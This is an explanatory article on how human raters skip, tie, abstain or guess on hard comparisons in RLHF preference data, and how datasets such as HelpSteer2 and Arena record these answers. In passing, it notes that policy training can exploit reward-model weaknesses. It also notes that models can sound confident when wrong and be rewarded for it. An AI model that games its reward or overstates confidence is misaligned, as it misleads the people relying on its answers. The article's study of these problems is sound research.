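# Skipped and "can't tell" comparisons on hard cases in preference data for reward models

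## Why would a rater decline to compare two AI answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly large language models, on people's judgements of their output. In each comparison, a rater, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many comparisons to score any response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The method suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a refusal. It became famous with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one component of post-training, the procedures that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

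A comparison requires the rater to judge which of two AI answers is better. Often the rater can't, and skips the item, reports that they can't tell, or picks one anyway. The effect on the scores depends on how comparisons are converted into scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. Each response has a number, its reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

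P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The reward gap is the difference r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 gives a 50% probability that a rater prefers A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the odds are 73 to 27, and the gap is almost exactly 1. The probability depends only on the gap. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change any probability, so scores of 5 and 4 mean the same as scores of 105 and 104.

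To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to minimise a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred).

Suppose the model currently scores A 1 point higher than B. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. If a hundred raters judged the same pair and 73 chose A, these effects would balance at a gap of 1.

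*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that in real preference data, raters typically compare each response with just one other, once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. The reward model therefore has to infer most of what it learns about a response from features that the response shares with others. A comparison without a winner adds no term to the Bradley-Terry loss, so the scores of its two responses depend entirely on what the model has learned from other comparisons.

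The next stage trains the language model to raise those scores. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is there because training could otherwise find responses that score well by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

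The formula also rests on assumptions about raters, which Sun and colleagues spell out. Every response has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias for that response, and picks whichever response seems higher. Across raters, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) that is the same for every pair. Such a rater always picks one, so the model has no outcome for someone who looks at both responses and gives no verdict.

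### What a rater can answer

How much a rater can express depends on the interface. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option because its number of steps is even. Arena, a public site where visitors judge the responses of two anonymous models, has a tie button. Some projects still use a forced choice, where the rater must name one response as better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required raters to prefer one of two research reports, and used a majority vote among at least three raters per pair to handle any ambiguity.

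Across such interfaces, a rater can choose A, choose B, declare a tie, answer "can't tell", skip the item, or guess. A rater who declares a tie has compared the responses and judged them about equally good, which puts the gap in quality near zero. Answering "can't tell" or skipping is an abstention and leaves the gap unknown.

Interfaces often use the same option for raters who can't judge and raters who find faults in the material. The human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered A, B, "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". The last label covers a rater who has established that both responses are wrong as well as one who couldn't judge them. *UltraMedical* (2024), a collection of biomedical training data, let its expert reviewers choose A, choose B or skip, with instructions to skip when they lacked the knowledge to judge or when the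 question or the answers contained errors. A count of those skips therefore combines gaps in the reviewers' knowledge with errors in the material.

A guess is harder to deal with because it looks exactly like a choice in the data. A forced choice makes raters guess when they have no view, but milder pressure can have a similar effect. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of single sentences written by Google's Gemini models, a simpler task than comparing two responses. Participants could select "Can't confidently assess" or skip, but they were asked to try not to, and the analysis scored each "Can't confidently assess" as an error. On average they were right 75.1% of the time. Some unknown share of the remaining quarter must come from people who would have abstained if the instructions had been neutral.

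Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to preference data, drawing on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people, asked the same political question months apart, answered almost at random. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Ghafouri and colleagues expect non-attitudes when the material is unfamiliar, abstract or value-laden, but not when one response is plainly better.

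One way to look for guessing is to ask raters the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, on a scale that included "about the same". They favoured the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" answers were so unstable that the researchers left them out of their model tests. The sample is tiny, and an unstable answer isn't necessarily a guess, since a real but weak preference would be unstable too.

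### Reasons for declining

The most innocent reason is that the responses are nearly equal. Suppose a user asks for one tip on starting to jog. Response A advises running slowly enough to hold a conversation, and response B advises an easy pace at which you can still talk. Looking up facts or consulting an expert wouldn't help a rater choose between them. Pairs like this are common because developers usually draw both responses from the same model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, reports that even its own authors, who knew the task as well as anyone could, agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four outputs. Random picking would give 25% agreement.

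A rater may also lack the knowledge or time to check the answers. For example, a prompt might ask for a proof that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous. For a given tolerance, every point of the interval has some distance within which the function stays inside that tolerance, and the proof needs one distance that works everywhere. Response A reduces the problem to finitely many points, then takes the smallest of their distances. Response B takes the smallest distance over all the points at once, which fails because infinitely many positive distances may shrink towards zero, leaving no smallest one. The two proofs have the same length, notation and last line. A mathematician would almost always pick A, but both proofs would look competent to a rater who never studied analysis.

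Current models make this kind of pair more likely because they rarely make surface mistakes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-source language models, observes that a mathematical paper written with such models' help can read well and still contain a basic flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. Even qualified readers disagree about such flaws. When several evaluators graded the same AI-written solutions for *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that even relative judgements are also hard to collect for long factual answers and advanced code.

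Time limits have a similar effect, since a rater can miss an error by not reaching it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' reading through their mouse movements and found that they often stopped before the end of a response, especially the one they later rejected. More time only partly helps. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

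Some raters decline because both responses are bad, which is logically a weak reason. Lambert stresses that "chosen" in preference data means only better than the alternative. A reward model can therefore learn from a well-judged pair of wrong answers. For example, a drug dose that is wrong by a tenth is better than one that is wrong by a factor of ten. A rater who rejects both may be leaving a real difference in quality unrecorded, perhaps because picking the better answer feels like endorsing it.

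In other cases the rater understands both responses but does not know what to reward. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined by hand why raters had disagreed in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one response the model introduced itself as a database server, and in the other it printed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. Vague prompts like this contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements, and different preferences about length contributed to 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Raters also disagreed over whether a model should refuse a request, and over which of two refusals was better. The rating instructions can be vague too. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another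 and actionable to a third. These disagreements are between people who did answer, but a single rater can feel the same conflict. Better instructions might resolve it, but more subject knowledge would not.

Finally, raters may find the content distressing. *Locating Risk* (2025) collects evidence of burnout, secondary trauma and post-traumatic stress among people who label hateful or violent text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind study, annotators rating the toxicity of model output could opt out of the task, and some did. Opting out of a whole task leaves no skip on any particular item, so even a dataset that keeps its skips won't show the loss.

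### Close and expertise-limited comparisons

A rater may decline to compare either the jogging tips or the proofs, but the two cases call for opposite conclusions. The tips are a close comparison, meaning the reward gap is near zero, so the developer loses very little when a rater declines. The proofs are an expertise-limited comparison, meaning the gap may be large but this rater cannot detect or check the difference. Closeness depends only on the two responses, while an expertise limit also depends on the rater, so a different rater may be able to judge the same pair.

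A small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula makes the difference exact. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward gap by a number β, which measures how closely a judgement follows the underlying rewards. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) uses the same number to represent how noisy a teacher's choices are. If β is 1 for a well-informed rater, that rater picks the better response 57% of the time on the jogging tips, where the gap is 0.3, and 95% of the time on the proofs, where the gap is 3. If another rater's β on the proofs is 0.1, the product is again 0.3, and that rater picks the better proof 57% of the time, the same rate as for the jogging tips.

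Collecting more of these votes would not distinguish the two situations, because the votes reveal only the product of β and the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states formally that β cannot be estimated without some outside reference for the rewards. Much of the practical work has avoided the problem by holding β fixed. An influential early scheme, which the survey traces to Christiano and colleagues in 2017, assumed that raters follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. The scheme therefore treats guessing as equally common on jogging tips and proofs, though a lay rater has far more reason to guess on the proofs.

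A tie vote does not show which situation holds either. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were draws. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, but how close the two models' ratings were hardly affected the chance of a draw. Many of these ties probably mean that both models got an easy question right. On the proofs, a tie from a lay rater would mean only that the proofs look alike to that rater, and a reward model trained to treat the tie as equal quality would learn a gap of zero instead of 3.

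A rater with low β answers almost at random, but untrained raters can do worse by consistently favouring the wrong response. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* warns that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that people reward them for it. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the raters then share a bias towards one response, which the formula does not allow for. If the faulty proof were the more fluent one and 70% of lay raters chose it, the best-fitting gap would be about −0.85, when the true gap is +3. More votes from the same people would make the reward model's estimate more precise, but its sign would still be wrong. A rater who abstained on that pair would leave a comparison out of the data instead of adding an error.

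## What do preference datasets record when a rater declines?

An abstention does less harm than a confident error, but only if the reward model's training data still records it as an abstention. That depends on which answers the developers let raters give and how they store them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists many of the design choices involved, such as how many annotators to use, what form their answers should take and whether to average out their disagreements, and observes that existing pipelines make these choices in "strikingly different ways". Projects also differ in how they store a "can't tell" answer, which may become a 50/50 label, become a narrow win for one response, or go unrecorded.

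### A rule from 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking contractors to compare video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up arrow to declare a tie, and the down arrow for "can't tell". The instructions told them to declare a tie if the clips looked about the same, and to press "can't tell" if they didn't understand what was happening or found it hard to evaluate.

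For each comparison the researchers stored the two clips and a pair of weights, μ(1) and μ(2), that add up to 1. A choice put all the weight on one clip, and a tie put half on each. "Can't tell" produced no entry. The reward model then minimised

loss = −μ(1) log P(1 preferred) − μ(2) log P(2 preferred).

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss when the rater makes a choice. For a tie, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward gap is zero. It rises to 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 1.55 at a gap of 3, so training on a tie draws the two scores together. A deleted comparison has no effect on the scores, so the rule treats ties and abstentions differently.

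Some kinds of comparison were more likely to be deleted than others. In one task, a moving cart had to balance a pendulum. The instructions told contractors to expect many "can't tells" when the pendulum was off the side of the screen, and to prefer a visible, upright pendulum to one out of view. Clips with the pendulum out of view would therefore have entered the database mostly in comparisons they lost. This was probably harmless in the cart task, but it is an early case of selective labelling, where the features of a comparison affect whether it has a label. Nobody can reconstruct the deleted comparisons from the database, because it has no rows for them.

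The Atari contractors were also instructed to avoid "can't tell" as much as possible unless they were truly confused, so some mild confusion must have been recorded as choices or ties.

### Interfaces that require a choice

Several influential language-model datasets have no option for a tie or "can't tell". Anthropic released one of the earliest with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), it contains more than 160,000 pairs of responses and records which response the rater preferred in each. It does not mark which preferences were guesses. Wang and colleagues cite this dataset and Meta's Llama 2 as precedents for forcing raters to choose.

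Some forced-choice designs also record how strongly the rater prefers the chosen response. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, let annotators mark either response as "better" or "slightly better". Some pairs differed only in punctuation, and the researchers told annotators to mark one response as slightly better anyway. About 18% of the labels were "slightly better", and these mix small but real preferences with arbitrary picks between near-identical texts. If a developer later keeps only the winner of each pair, a choice based on punctuation counts as much as one based on a factual error.

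A forced choice can also record information that did not come from the rater. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Volunteers could press the space bar for "equal", but the researchers asked them to avoid it so that each of the 400 queries would yield a decision. Above each animation, the researchers displayed the robot's total reward as a reference for volunteers who did not know which was better. They stress that people often disagree with this number, and in their illustrated comparison most volunteers preferred the animation with the lower total. But on the hardest pairs, a volunteer who relied on the totals would have recorded the existing reward function's ranking as a human preference. The paper does not report how often that happened, or how often volunteers pressed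 the space bar.

A dataset can require raters to choose and still record which choices were guesses. *PADMÉ* (2026), a project that tests automated judges of AI agents, had annotators pick the better of two conversations and then rate their confidence as 0, 50 or 100. The instructions define 0 as a guess and 50 as leaning one way. *PADMÉ* stored the confidence as 0, 1 or 2 alongside the choice, so an analyst can remove the guesses or give them less weight. A confidence of 0 still doesn't show whether the conversations were nearly equal or the annotator lacked the expertise to judge them.

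### One button for several answers

Other projects allow a neutral answer but give it more than one meaning. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built a labelling platform and collected comparisons of robot, game and driving clips from about 100 crowdworkers. Workers could choose left, right or "equal", and the instructions allowed "equal" when they could not decide. The platform stored every "equal" as (0.5, 0.5), so ties and undecided comparisons both train the reward model towards giving the two clips the same reward. Christiano and colleagues used that label only for ties and deleted comparisons that contractors could not judge.

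Quality control did not separate ties from uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues mixed in some clips that experts had labelled, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. On a driving task, this filter and worked examples brought agreement with the experts to 98%. Such a check can identify workers who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but it can't show whether a conscientious worker who pressed "equal" judged two turns equally good or couldn't tell which was better.

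In the audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators chose a tie on 36.5% of 1,500 pairs and the merged "Both bad / cannot judge" option on 8.3%. The researchers scored both as half a win for each side, which made 44.8% of the pairs neutral. Most of the 8.3% were probably pairs of bad answers, because annotators could see the correct answer and rarely needed specialist knowledge, but the labels can't confirm this because they don't separate the two cases. The audit was meant to check an automatic scoring method, and half-wins do little damage there. In training data for a reward model, the same conversion would record two answers as equally good when nobody had managed to judge them.

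*RAT* (2024), a study of a method for improving models' reasoning, used a labelling screen with the heading of Chatbot Arena (now Arena). It counted "Both are bad" as a tie. The screen also had a "Skip" button, but "Skip" is not among the four answers that the paper lists for scoring. Tang and colleagues could count the draws in Arena's own public votes, but a visitor who can't decide may also close the page without voting, which leaves no entry in the dataset.

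*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, gave raters a five-point scale with "Equally good" in the middle. If a question made no sense, raters could tick a box and submit the task without comparing the answers, though they were told to use the box sparingly. The box didn't cover cases where raters understood the question but couldn't check the answers. In those cases, they were told to use a search engine, and if the search failed, "Equally good" was the only neutral rating left.

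Converting ratings into comparisons can create ties that no rater declared. OpenAssistant, a dataset written and labelled by volunteers, includes five-point ratings of single responses for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. A developer can treat the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. Wang and colleagues could test this conversion because their raters had both scored each response and compared the two. Raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so the conversion would have wrongly labelled nearly half of these pairs as ties.

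### How developers filter weak preferences

HelpSteer2-Preference documents unusually well how raters' answers became training data. Raters had six graded choices, from "much better" to "slightly better" for each response. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look closely at small differences. Raters could choose a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", when both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

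Under the guidelines, raters who thought two responses were otherwise tied were to prefer the shorter one. If three raters all see a tie and follow this rule, they will all record the shorter response as slightly better. The reward model then learns a preference for brevity that came from the guidelines.

Three to five raters saw each pair, and some skipped tasks they could not rate effectively. Skips and "neither valid" answers together left under 10% of the pairs with fewer than three usable judgements. The paper gives no separate figure for skips, and the combined figure leaves out many of them, since a pair skipped by two of its five raters still has three judgements.

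The developers then filtered what remained:

1. They coded the graded choices from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better), and kept the three most similar judgements for each pair.
2. They dropped 10% of the pairs because those three judgements still differed by more than two points.
3. They averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.
4. They dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, because such weak preferences might add noise. This left 7,118 pairs out of about 9,100.

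These rules remove weak preferences and also every split vote among the three retained judgements, at either step 2 or step 4. The scale has no zero, so judgements that favour different responses but lie within two points of each other must be a mix of −1 and 1. Three such judgements average either −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero. The training set therefore contains only pairs on which those raters favoured the same response.

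Pairs with strong disagreement can stay in the dataset even when pairs with milder disagreement are dropped. Suppose five raters answer −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest judgements, 1, 2 and 2, average 1.67, so the pair enters training as a clear win for response 2. The judgements of the two raters who thought response 1 was clearly better are discarded.

Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), rose from 0.49 to 0.88 over the whole process. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of reliable data. However, part of the rise is automatic because the filters remove disagreement before the final measurement. High agreement in the released labels is therefore weak evidence that raters found the original comparisons easy.

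For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 pairs with the same seven options. They recruited raters with relevant degrees, programming experience or language skills for the specialist parts, which should reduce the number of comparisons that raters lack the expertise to judge. But a single "Neither response is valid" removed the whole pair, even if every other rater had named a winner. If each rater independently had a 10% chance of giving that answer, 27% of pairs shown to three raters would be lost, and 41% of pairs shown to five. The description of the filter does not give the number of pairs removed. The developers left pairs that averaged zero out of reward model training but released them, so other researchers can study or use them.

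The share of weak preferences also seems to depend on how the labelling was organised. In HelpSteer3-Preference, judgements cluster around "better" on each side in the general, science and code parts, but around zero in the multilingual part. The developers suggest that Scale AI, which supplied raters for the first three parts, may have trained them to give stronger judgements than the raters from Translated, who handled the multilingual part. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, taken from an older collection called ShareGPT, were easier. Neither explanation fits every case, because Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where judgements cluster around zero, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. Whatever the cause, a filter that drops averages of zero will remove a larger share of some parts than of others, for reasons that may have little to do with the responses.

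The table sets these designs side by side.

| Source | Options offered | What the developers stored or used | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Left, right, tie, "can't tell" | A choice, or 50/50 for a tie; no entry for "can't tell" | How often raters abstained, and on which clips |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | A choice of one response | The preferred response | Which choices were guesses |
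| *AlpacaFarm* | "Better" or "slightly better" for either response | A graded choice | Whether "slightly better" was a real preference or an arbitrary pick |
| Cao and colleagues | Left, right, and a discouraged "equal" | A winner for nearly every pair | Whether the volunteer judged the clips or followed the displayed reward |
| *PADMÉ* | Left or right, then confidence | The choice and the confidence | Why the annotator guessed |
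| Yuan and colleagues | Left, right, "equal" | 50/50 for every "equal" | Whether "equal" was a tie or an abstention |
| *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* | A, B, tie, "Both bad / cannot judge" | Half a win each for the last two | Whether the answers were bad or the annotator couldn't judge |
| *WebGPT* | Five-point scale with "Equally good", and a box for senseless questions | A rating, or a flag on the question | Whether "Equally good" concealed a failed check |
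| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Six graded choices, "neither valid", skipping | The average of the three closest judgements, if not zero | Skips, split votes and outlying judgements |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Six graded choices, "neither valid" | The same average, with zeros released but not used in training | Every pair with a "neither valid" answer |

### Reassigning skipped items

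A project can also reassign a skipped comparison to one rater after another until somebody answers. The finished dataset then has a label for every comparison and no sign that anyone declined. Assigning several raters to every pair from the start, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, has a similar effect, because the pair can still get a label from the other raters when one skips it.

Published accounts of how skipped comparisons are reassigned are hard to find, and the closest documented procedure deals with disagreement between annotators. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge how well AI agents operate computers, had three annotators label each recording of an agent's work. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the recording together and agreed on a final verdict. This sent difficult recordings to people with more experience and more time, rather than to the next available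 annotator as an ordinary queue would. The labelling and checking took roughly 800 hours of human work.

The difference matters for expertise-limited comparisons such as the earlier pair of proofs, only one of which is sound. Suppose one rater in ten is a mathematician, who always answers and picks the sound proof 95% of the time. The others are lay raters, who skip the pair 80% of the time and, when they answer, pick the faulty but more fluent proof 70% of the time.

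A randomly chosen rater then has a 28% chance of returning a judgement, which is the average response probability for the pair. Mathematicians contribute 10 percentage points of this and lay raters contribute 18. On average, the pair will go to between three and four raters before it gets a label, and 64% of the labels will come from lay raters, although each of them usually skips. Over many such pairs, the labels would favour the sound proof only 53% of the time. A reward model fitted to them would learn a gap of about 0.13, whereas the mathematicians' judgements imply a gap of 3, so an expertise-limited comparison would look like a close one.

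Reassignment works much better if raters skip whenever they lack the knowledge to judge. If the lay raters in this example always skipped, each comparison would go to ten people on average, every label would come from a mathematician, and 95% of the labels would be right. Reassignment selects for willingness to answer, so it helps only to the extent that the raters who are willing to answer are also the ones who know more.

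A developer who stored every skip with an identifier for the rater could at least see which labels came after several skips. The proofs would show an average of 2.6 skips per label, and the developer could send those proofs to a specialist. Once the software discards the skips, the developer can't distinguish a label given after three raters skipped the comparison from one given by the first rater.

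## Do raters abstain on the hard comparisons, or do they guess?

The reassignment example assumed that a lay rater skips a pair of proofs 80% of the time. Real raters probably abstain much less often. Few projects record skips, and the most detailed records come from a simpler task than comparing two responses. In those records, people abstain more often as items get harder, but most still answer the hard ones.

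### Abstention in text classification

For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) paid Upwork workers to sort 3,000 news articles, 3,000 complaints about financial products and 3,000 film plots into categories. Ten workers labelled every article and complaint, and nine labelled every film plot. An unsure worker could abstain by entering 0. The researchers checked each file for invalid entries before paying, but they counted 0 as valid, so workers apparently lost no pay by abstaining.

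| Texts | Categories | Average accuracy | Average abstention | Wrong labels per abstention (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 74.1% | 3.4% | About 7 |
| Financial complaints | 6 | 78.6% | 7.9% | About 2 |
| Film plots | 4 | 56.5% | 3.0% | About 14 |

Workers abstained least on the film plots, even though they were most likely to be wrong there. Some of the wrong labels must be guesses, but others may be firm opinions that differ from the official answer. Someone who thinks a plot is a comedy has no reason to feel unsure just because the benchmark lists it as a drama. On 89 of the news articles, no worker gave the official category. One of these articles reported that currency traders had turned pessimistic about the dollar. The benchmark listed it as world news, but nine workers chose business and one chose sports. The nine were hardly guessing, and their answer is arguably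 better than the benchmark's.

A second analysis of the complaints shows that workers abstained more often on harder ones. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, wanted a statistical method for choosing which items to send to people who may abstain. They measured difficulty by a classifier's uncertainty about complaints outside its training data. Workers abstained 2.8% of the time in the tenth of complaints where the classifier was most certain, and 17.3% of the time in the tenth where it was least certain.

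Workers' response probabilities also varied, from about 75% to about 97%. This range is wider than the gap between easy and hard complaints, so whether a complaint got a label depended at least as much on who received it as on how hard it was.

Even in the hardest tenth, workers gave nearly five answers for every abstention. That ratio doesn't show how many of the answers were right. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan replaced each answer with the official category, because their method assumes that any label a worker returns is correct.

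### Evidence from preference tasks

Raters may abstain more or less often when comparing responses than when sorting complaints. Guessing is more tempting in a comparison because a blind guess between two responses is right half the time, compared with one time in six for six complaint categories. Two responses also nearly always differ in something visible, such as length or tone, and a rater who can't check the substance can choose by that. But an expert comparison takes more reading and knowledge than sorting a complaint about a bank, which should make abstention more common.

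A complaint about a debt collector pursuing a student loan is hard to classify because it fits two categories. That resembles a close comparison, so the complaints data also provides little evidence about comparisons that are hard because the rater lacks expertise.

Skip rates from real preference tasks would answer this question, but projects seldom publish them. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of chatbot evaluation, shows one way this evidence is lost. Two experienced researchers compared 400 pairs of conversations and could answer "cannot tell". The project then discarded every "cannot tell" pair to keep its test data accurate. This makes sense for a test set, but it leaves only the pairs that the researchers felt able to judge.

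Large projects may also decide in advance what raters should skip. In the guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters to flag and leave unrated any task that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Outside the code part of the dataset, raters also had to skip any task in which either response contained non-trivial code. The coding rule probably prevents many guesses by people who can't program. But the advice rule would make a rater with a medical degree skip a question about a patient's treatment that they could judge well. These skips depend on the topic and not on what the rater knows, and there is no flag for a rater who can't follow the subject. A count of flagged tasks would therefore be a poor measure of how often specialists reached the limits of their knowledge.

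*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of expert comparisons with a published breakdown. Researchers submit a question about the scientific literature, read two long answers with citations, and vote for either answer, a tie or "both bad". There is no "can't tell" option. Of 20,832 votes, 88.8% named a winner, 8.4% were ties and 2.8% were "both bad".

People who vote on their own questions are probably better qualified than paid raters who are given someone else's. But a researcher who asks about the challenges of characterising large RNA molecules may not know the answer, and checking the cited papers takes far longer than voting. Some of the 88.8% are almost certainly guesses, and there is no way to tell which from the votes. The best automated judge that Zhao and colleagues tested agreed with the votes only 65.1% of the time, which could be because the judge was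 weak, the votes were arbitrary, or both.

*ReFigBench* (2026) provides better evidence of guessing on close comparisons. In this benchmark, AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. People compared pairs of reconstructions and did not have to name a winner, but they named one in 2,990 of 4,270 judgements (70%). An automated judge also scored every reconstruction. People preferred the higher-scoring reconstruction 87.0% of the time when the scores were at least 10 points apart, and 46.7% of the time when they were less than 2 points apart, which is about what coin flips would give.

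People therefore named a winner on hundreds of pairs where their choices were unrelated to the scores, even though they could have called a tie. They may have been guessing, or they may have seen real differences that the automated judge missed, since the sign of a tiny score difference is unreliable. But people agreed with one another only 59.1% of the time on the 154 pairs that more than one person judged.

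*PhyGround* (2026) found that skips were rare and had no clear relation to difficulty. The study asked students and graduates to rate AI-generated videos from 1 to 5 for physical realism, such as whether dropped objects fall and poured water stays in one stream. The researchers sorted the videos into four levels of difficulty by how much annotators disagreed about them. Annotators spent longest on the hardest videos, and a few became slightly more likely to give the same score on every question. Identical scores look like a set of answers, but they are close to an abstention because they don't distinguish one physical law from another.

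This result conflicts with the pattern in the complaints, but less than it seems to. Disagreement measures difficulty only where people completed their ratings, so it could miss videos that were hard enough to make people skip. The researchers also chose everyday scenes that need no training in physics. *PhyGround* is therefore good evidence that people will try to answer when a task looks familiar, but weak evidence about what they do when they lack the knowledge to judge.

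### Draws are common on easy questions

Few skip rates are available, and evidence from Arena suggests that draws are a poor substitute, even though a draw also leaves a comparison without a winner. Draws in Arena are more likely on very easy and very objective queries, while workers abstained more on hard complaints.

Rating systems for AI models borrowed their treatment of draws from games such as chess, where a draw suggests that the two players are about equally strong. After a draw, the system moves the two ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues tested whether this makes sense using about 160,000 comparisons from Arena. Taking the comparisons in chronological order, they predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. They repeated the exercise without updating the ratings after draws.

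Ignoring draws when rating the models made predictions about 1–3% more accurate in relative terms, even though the results being predicted still included draws. In most cases that is one percentage point or less, since the systems predicted fewer than half of the results (win, loss or draw) correctly. Leaving out an equal number of battles at random did not help, so the gain did not come just from using less data. Counting draws had moved the ratings of unequal models closer together.

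The link between draws and easy queries rests on difficulty ratings by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Tang and colleagues had it rate 3,000 queries on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were significantly more likely only on queries rated 0, and difficulty made no significant difference above that level.

The flat pattern on harder queries is ambiguous. Two models should be less likely to succeed equally on a hard query, which would reduce draws. Visitors should also be less able to tell good answers from bad ones, which would increase draws if some of them press the tie button. These effects may cancel, but the votes can't show whether they do because visitors who can't judge have no separate button to say so.

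Researchers declared a tie in 8.4% of votes in *SciArena*, compared with 30–40% in the Arena datasets. This gap fits the idea that draws happen mostly on easy questions. But *SciArena* also has longer answers and different voters, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

A dataset that merges ties with abstentions could hide both trends. Suppose 30% of raters declare a tie on an easy comparison and 3% abstain, while on a hard comparison 15% declare a tie and 18% abstain. If the interface has one neutral button for both responses, 33% of raters press it on each comparison, and the two comparisons look equally difficult. But the ties on the easy comparison are evidence of a reward gap near zero, while the abstentions on the hard one are evidence only that those raters couldn't judge it.

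### Answering without an opinion

A rater who guesses gives a non-attitude, the kind of answer Converse found in political surveys. Such answers don't predict what people do or what they think about related questions. Educated people can give them too, because even a well-informed person may never have considered the question. A specialist who must choose between two unfamiliar research plans could be in that position.

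Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of non-attitudes in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, whose annotators gave scores from 0 to 100. They compared the scores one annotator gave to two nearly identical items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 19.9% of these pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful a prompt was, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

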